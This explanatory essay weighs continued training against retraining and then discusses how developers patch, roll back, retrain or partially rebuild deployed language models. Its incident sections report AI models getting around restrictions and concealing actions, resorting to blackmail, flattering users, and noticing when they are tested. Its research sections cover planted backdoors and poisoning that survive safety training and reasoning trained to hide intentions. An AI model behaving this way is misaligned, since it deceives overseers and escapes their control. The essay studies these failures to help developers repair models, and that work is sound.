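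If a share $r$ of the training text is replay, learning each new token takes $1/(1-r)$ times as much compute. A quarter replay therefore raises the compute by a third, and half replay doubles it, as *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. With half replay, each update in the example takes 20 units. Retraining on all the text so far takes 110 units for the first new release, 120 for the second, and so on. Over five releases, continued training takes 100 units in total, compared with 650 for retraining.

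In general, let $D$ be the amount of old text and $n$ the amount of new text. Continuing costs as much as retraining when

$$\frac{n}{1-r} = D + n, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = \frac{D}{D+n}$$

Continued training therefore stops saving compute when replay's share of the update's training text reaches the old text's share of all the text. That threshold is 91% for the first update in the example, but only 50% when there is as much new text as old.

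The result also depends on whether anyone needs the releases in between. Ten updates take 200 units, the same as retraining once at the tenth release, so a developer who needs a new model only that often saves nothing by updating. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the last retrained model took 220 billion tokens by itself, half as many as the whole chain of updates. Continued training used fewer tokens there because the alternative was to retrain seven times.

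Better methods can make starting again the better choice much sooner. Suppose that between one release and the next, they reduce the compute needed for an equally good fresh run by 20%, and that updates to the old model can't use them. The second assumption overstates the case for starting again, because a developer can apply some improvements, such as cleaner data, to an existing model.

| New release | Continue with half replay | Retrain with the old methods | Retrain with the latest methods |
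|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 | 110 | 88 |
| 3rd | 20 | 130 | 67 |
| 5th | 20 | 150 | 49 |
| 8th | 20 | 180 | 30 |
| 11th | 20 | 210 | 18 |

A fresh run takes more units than another update until the eleventh release. But starting again also reduces the units needed for later updates, because they can build on the better methods. At the fifth release, a fresh run takes 29 units more than an update. Each later update then takes about 6.6 units instead of 20, so the developer recovers the extra units by the third one. Starting again at the first release would take 68 extra units and save only 4 on each later update, so the developer would need 17 more updates to recover them.

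With these numbers, a developer does best to continue training for several releases and then start again once its methods have improved enough, as OpenAI did when it trained Rerun. If methods improved by only 5% per release, a fresh run at the fifth release would take 116 units, and the developer would need 22 further updates to make up the difference.

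## When a released model is found faulty, what can be patched and what must be rebuilt?

For a routine update, a developer can choose the cheapest method that gives a good model. Once a fault has reached users, the developer also has to limit the harm quickly and make sure the fault is gone. These aims can conflict, because a new line in the system prompt can go out the same night but leaves the weights unchanged, and a full rebuild to replace them may take months.

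| Repair, fastest first | What the developer needs | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt or filters | Control of the software around the model | The fault itself, in the weights |
| Reload the previous model | A stored model without the fault | The older model's own faults |
| Train the fault away | Examples of better behaviour, and tests that did not guide the training | Possibly the fault, in situations the training did not cover |
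| Partial rebuild | A checkpoint from before the fault, and the recipe for the later stages | Everything the model learned before the checkpoint |
| Full rebuild | The whole recipe, corrected, and the compute to run it | Faults in the recipe that nobody has found |

### Is the fault in the weights?

In August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the problem to three bugs in the software and machines that run the model.

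The first bug began on August 5, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the original request, so some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The second bug made the model occasionally choose very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an answer to an English question. The third sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration.

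An earlier patch had hidden the third bug for eight months. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most likely token occasionally went missing, and its engineers wrote a workaround. In August they fixed what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in the compiler for one type of chip. Hashimoto had warned that a tool that keeps repairing a symptom can hide the underlying fault.

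Neither retraining the model nor restoring older weights would have fixed any of the three faults. Anthropic corrected the routing and withdrew the other two changes, starting on September 2. Its tests had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

A developer can look for this kind of fault by running the same stored weights with an earlier version of the serving software or on different hardware. If the fault disappears, the weights are probably sound. The developer has to store the serving software as well as the weights, and repeat the comparison many times because the fault can be intermittent. Anthropic's compiler bug came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

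### Changing the prompt

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless fault in the weights. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

A reward that OpenAI designed to encourage the Nerdy personality was the main cause. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The habit then spread to answers given without that personality. OpenAI also found many examples containing the two words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. When developers reuse a model's answers as training data, a habit that one reward encouraged can pass to later models trained without that reward.

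OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but it had already started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. It therefore added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its programming tool. Going back to the previous model would not have removed the habit, because that model had it too.

OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblins back. The command works because the instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model. A prompt change covers only the products that use the prompt, so programmers who call the same model with their own instructions don't get the repair. That hardly matters for a verbal habit, but it leaves an obvious way around the repair when the fault is one that someone could exploit.

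### Reloading the previous model

OpenAI used a prompt change as a first step when its GPT-4o update turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timing:

- **Thursday, April 24.** OpenAI began to release the update, and finished the next day.
- **Sunday, April 27.** After two days of monitoring, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm.
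- **Monday, April 28.** OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

An operator can start a server from an old image in minutes. OpenAI needed a day to return to its earlier model because it had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. This was still far quicker than any form of training, and it gave users a model whose behaviour OpenAI already knew from use.

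It also discarded the whole update, which OpenAI had meant to improve the model's use of memory and user feedback and to give it fresher data. OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but its early assessment was that the combination caused the sycophancy. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Traugott and Brown had doubted that administrators can tell in advance which changes are independent, and OpenAI's changes to its training recipe were evidently not independent.

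Reloading the earlier version therefore gives the developer time to repair the training recipe. OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, lists changes to core training techniques and system prompts as steps beyond the rollback. OpenAI post-trains its models from a pretrained base, so it could do a partial rebuild from that base with corrected rewards.

Sometimes the previous model is worse in other ways. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited group of users in April 2026, can take reckless actions when working on its own. But in the tests Anthropic describes in the model's system card, attempts to misuse it succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Going back to Opus 4.6 would have given up that improvement.

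A reload also works only on machines the developer controls. If the developer has published the weights, other people will keep running their copies, much as old Debian images with the xz backdoor remained available after Debian fixed the source.

### Training the fault away

Early versions of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used internally, caused a few dozen significant incidents. Some versions tried to get around restrictions that stopped them from finishing a task, and a few tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic changed the training at several points in response.

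In a separate report on the model's risks, Anthropic says it added reinforcement learning tasks that penalised the model for giving itself extra permissions, using destructive workarounds and doing much more than the user had asked. Some tasks started after the misbehaviour had happened, to train the model to admit it and avoid making things worse. According to the system card, the final model was "greatly improved", but the tendencies were not completely absent.

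Training against a known fault can also make the test for it unreliable. If the developer trains on the test questions, or keeps adjusting the training until the model passes, the model may learn to behave well only on questions of that kind. Anthropic tries to avoid this by keeping three sets of material separate. Its researchers develop the repair using a simple test that recreates the fault, and train the model on examples that are deliberately unlike that test. To see whether the improvement carries over to other situations, they use a third set of checks that played no part in developing the repair, including audits and monitoring of the model in use.

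Patching a faulty model takes time. Anthropic spent several months developing a repair for one group of behaviours, in which models resorted to blackmail. The extra training may be short, but the developer first has to understand what caused the fault. A partial rebuild would need much of the same investigation.

Passing a test after such training doesn't prove that the fault is gone. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues planted faults in language models and found that safety training didn't remove them. More recent work has found the same problem with faults that nobody planted. When developers fine-tune a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, it may also start to misbehave in unrelated conversations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models with this fault on up to 10,000 further examples of helpful, harmless conversation.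 The models could then pass the standard tests, but they still misbehaved when a request resembled the original bad data.

Mixing good data with the bad from the start had a similar effect. When 20% of the fine-tuning data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions when the instructions contained cues from the code. Dubiński and colleagues still think such measures are worthwhile because these often reduce misbehaviour even when the cues are present.

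Adding clean data can make a fault worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with little effect by itself could create a hidden backdoor when mixed with similar clean data. A model trained only on the bad examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions in the relevant setting, compared with 4.3% for the model without this training. When bad examples made up only 20% of the training set and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate hardly changed, so a standard test would have missed the difference.

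Clarke and colleagues explain that the model learns from the contrast between the clean and bad examples which feature the bad ones share, and then links the behaviour to that feature. They worked mainly with two small language models, of roughly 4 and 8 billion weights. They mixed the two kinds of data in a single run, so their experiments don't show what happens when a developer adds clean data after the bad. But a developer who dilutes a suspect dataset can't assume that a smaller proportion of bad data is safer.

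When the developer knows which data caused the fault, tests of a repaired model should include prompts that resemble that data. Rebuilding the model without the data avoids much of the uncertainty about whether the fault remains, since the new model was never trained on it.

### Replaying a run without the bad data

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025, revised 2026) describes a partial rebuild that removes chosen training examples and repeats everything else exactly. The developer has to plan for this before training, because it requires saved checkpoints and a log.

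The log has one record for each microbatch, a small group of examples that the GPU processes together. Each record takes up 32 bytes:

| Contents | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Short code for checking the list of examples and their order | 8 |
| Random seed | 8 |
| Learning rate | 4 |
| Number of the optimizer step | 4 |
| Number of examples | 2 |
| Mark for the last microbatch before an update | 2 |
| Checksum to detect a damaged record | 4 |

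A separate file lists the examples by number. For a run on a model with 2.8 billion weights, the log and this list took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for a single checkpoint.

To remove some examples, the developer does the following:

1. Find the first optimizer step that used any of them, and load the latest checkpoint from before that step.
2. Make a copy of the training data without the unwanted examples.
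3. Repeat the rest of the run from the log. Wherever an unwanted example used to be, insert a dummy with a weight of zero, so that it adds nothing to the error.
4. If an update would now contain only dummies, skip it.

The dummies keep every other example in its original place. If the developer closed the gaps, later examples would move into different microbatches, with different random numbers and rounding, and the run might have fewer updates. X tried this on a model with 160 million weights and got different final weights in all four tests. Closing the gaps is also a legitimate way to train without the data, so a developer who promises an exact result has to specify which run the result should match.

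The error calculation needs similar care because training software often averages the error over a group of examples. In a group of four, each example counts for a quarter, but if the developer removes one, each of the others counts for a third. X's software adds up the errors instead, so removing an example doesn't change the weight of the rest.

X compared each replay with a reference run that kept the same examples in its data but ignored them. On three models with up to 2.8 billion weights, the weights and the optimizer's state matched bit for bit. The two runs shared most of their code, so a mistake in that code could have affected both and gone undetected. Each run used a single GPU and continued the training of an existing model. Exact repetition across many GPUs takes further work.

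Removing examples exactly doesn't guarantee that the model will behave differently. In one test, X removed 400 of 4,000 fine-tuning examples, and the model's scores on questions about the removed material hardly changed. X draws no conclusion from the result, because nobody had measured what the model knew before fine-tuning. Still, a model can learn the same thing from other text, so a developer who removes suspect documents has to test whether the fault is gone.

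The method also needs a list of bad examples. When the cause is a faulty reward, as with the goblins, the developer has to correct the reward and rerun reinforcement learning. The model will then write new answers, so the developer can't reproduce the rest of the run from the old log.

### How much of the run to repeat

The amount of training to repeat depends mainly on when the first bad example appears. Suppose $m$ bad examples are scattered at random through a run. They divide it into $m+1$ stretches, which are equally long on average, so the first bad example appears after about $1/(m+1)$ of the run. The developer has to repeat everything from there, which is an expected share of

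$$1 - \frac{1}{m+1} = \frac{m}{m+1}$$

With one bad example, the developer has to repeat 50% of training on average. With 20 it is about 95%, and with 203 it is 99.5%. These figures assume a checkpoint just before the first bad example. If the nearest checkpoint is earlier, the developer has to repeat more.

When X removed a random 5% of the examples from the run with the 2.8-billion-weight model, the only usable checkpoint was the starting point. The replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run, so the checkpoints saved almost no time.

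Repeating data increases the share of a training run that the developer must redo to remove a bad example. If a run goes through its data five times, a single bad example first appears, on average, halfway through the first pass. That is a tenth of the way through the run, so the developer has to repeat the remaining 90%.

A fault that entered late is much cheaper to remove. If all the bad examples fall at random within the last share $f$ of the run, the expected share to repeat is

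$$f \times \frac{m}{m+1}$$

If a run has 20 bad examples, all in its last 5%, removing them means repeating less than 5% of the steps. In X's tests on the smallest model, removing 203 examples from late in the run meant repeating 41% of the steps, because the nearest suitable checkpoint was some way back. More frequent checkpoints would have lowered that figure but required more storage.

Under the formula, a partial rebuild is therefore the better choice when the fault comes from post-training or from a dataset added near the end of pretraining. It helps little when pages from a bad source are spread throughout the pretraining data. A developer could make the least trusted sources easier to remove later by training on them last, but this might also give them more influence on the finished model.

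SISA, a training method that Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in 2021, limits how much must be retrained. The developer splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the ten models' answers. If one example is bad, only the model trained on it needs retraining, and checkpoints saved during that model's training can reduce the work further.

Scattered faults are a problem for SISA too. If 20 bad examples fall at random among ten parts, the expected number of parts affected is

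$$10 \times (1 - 0.9^{20}) \approx 8.8$$

SISA also has drawbacks when nothing is wrong. Each model learns from only a tenth of the data, and the developer has to run all ten for every answer. X's replay avoids both by keeping a single model trained in the usual way, but it saves less than SISA when there are only one or two bad examples.

### A training error in three Claude models

Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview discloses a fault that came from late training. Models like Claude write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before answering. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise this text, because a model could learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of it, which would mislead people who read it to check for bad intentions.

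In about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the scoring program access to the chain of thought. The affected episodes involved office tasks, graphical interface use and a small number of science and mathematics tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much it changed the models' reasoning, but thinks it may have affected their ability to reason without writing it down, or to keep secrets.

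Anthropic's account of the error does not mention retraining any of the three models. Reloading the previous model would not have avoided the problem, because it had the same fault. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for failing to notice the error across several releases, and says a smaller error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6. Redwood Research thinks that reading 100 random samples of what the scoring program received would probably have caught the later error. If 8% of the samples were affected, the chance of finding none in a random 100 would be about 1 in 4,000.

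In principle, Anthropic could have corrected the scoring program and partially rebuilt the model from a checkpoint saved before reinforcement learning. This would have been expensive for a model that receives a lot of reinforcement learning, and the benefit was uncertain because nobody had shown that the error did any harm.

Such a rebuild might not have removed every effect of this kind. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by earlier models, which had learned from models before them. According to Anthropic, some models earlier in this chain did have an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Even a full rebuild from random weights would bring back part of that influence if it used the same transcripts. To remove it, the developer would also have to replace those transcripts.

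### How does a developer know that a checkpoint is good?

A checkpoint can count as good because of its history or because of its test results. If the log shows that the developer saved the checkpoint before training reached a bad document, that document can't have affected the checkpoint's weights. This is strong evidence, but only for faults whose source the developer has already found.

When the source of a fault is unknown, the developer can test stored checkpoints to find when it began. If the fault persists once it appears, the developer can start with the middle checkpoint and keep halving the range, so six tests are enough for 64 checkpoints. OpenAI did something similar when it tracked how often its model mentioned goblins during training.

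The search is harder in pretraining because the developer may have to post-train each candidate checkpoint before testing it. The search can also stop at the wrong checkpoint if the fault appears only when a prompt contains particular cues.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have approved models whose faults their tests missed. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy at the time, so the earlier version it went back to had not passed one either. Its main evidence for that version was that people had already been using it.

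Anthropic held back the first usable version of Mythos Preview from most internal work for 24 hours while its staff ran about a dozen kinds of check. The staff found no sign of consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. Anthropic says the checks missed it because it was rare and occurred in long sessions, which are hard to reproduce in its automated tests.

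Finding rare faults takes very large tests. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of Mythos Preview's responses. If a fault appears in one response in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and those responses must come from the kind of work in which the fault occurs. The model may also behave differently in a test. In about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, researchers found internal signs that Mythos Preview was considering whether it was being tested.

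Checking the training data instead of the model can also miss problems. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues' results also indicate that a dataset that seems harmless when a developer tests it alone may be harmful in the full mixture.

The most useful checkpoint to rebuild from may be the least tested. A released model has been through millions of conversations, a far larger test than any developer runs before release, while a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining has had no users. But the earlier checkpoint has had less opportunity to acquire faults, particularly those that come from post-training. The developer still has to test the finished model from scratch.

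### How long can users wait?

A rebuild protects nobody until it is finished. Suppose a model gives 10 million answers a day, of which 10,000, or one in 1,000, are harmful. In this example, a partial rebuild takes 30 days, including tests. A prompt change takes effect immediately and prevents half of the harmful answers, and reloading an older model without the fault takes one day.

| What the developer does | Harmful answers before the rebuilt model is ready |
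|---|---|
| Waits for the rebuild | 300,000 |
| Changes the prompt, then waits | 150,000 |
| Reloads the older model | 10,000 |
| Changes the prompt, then reloads | 5,000 |

OpenAI followed the last of these sequences with GPT-4o. With these numbers, making the rebuild ten days faster would prevent 100,000 harmful answers if the faulty model stayed in service, but none if the developer had already reloaded a sound one. Keeping a recent, working model ready to reload therefore protects users better in the first month than a faster rebuild would, and it gives the developer time to find the cause.

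When every recent model has the fault, the developer must choose between a partial remedy, such as a prompt change, and withdrawing or restricting the model. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview and urged outside users not to deploy it where a reckless action could cause damage that is hard to reverse. These measures reduced the possible harm without changing the weights, but they relied on users to follow the advice.

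The severity of a fault matters as much as its frequency. OpenAI could put off fixing the goblins until a later model because they were at worst an annoyance. It had to deal with sycophancy sooner because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, some of them for deeply personal advice.

While a faulty model stays in use, its answers may also end up in the training data for its successor, as happened with the goblins. A developer that leaves such a model in service should at least label its output so that the next training run can exclude it.
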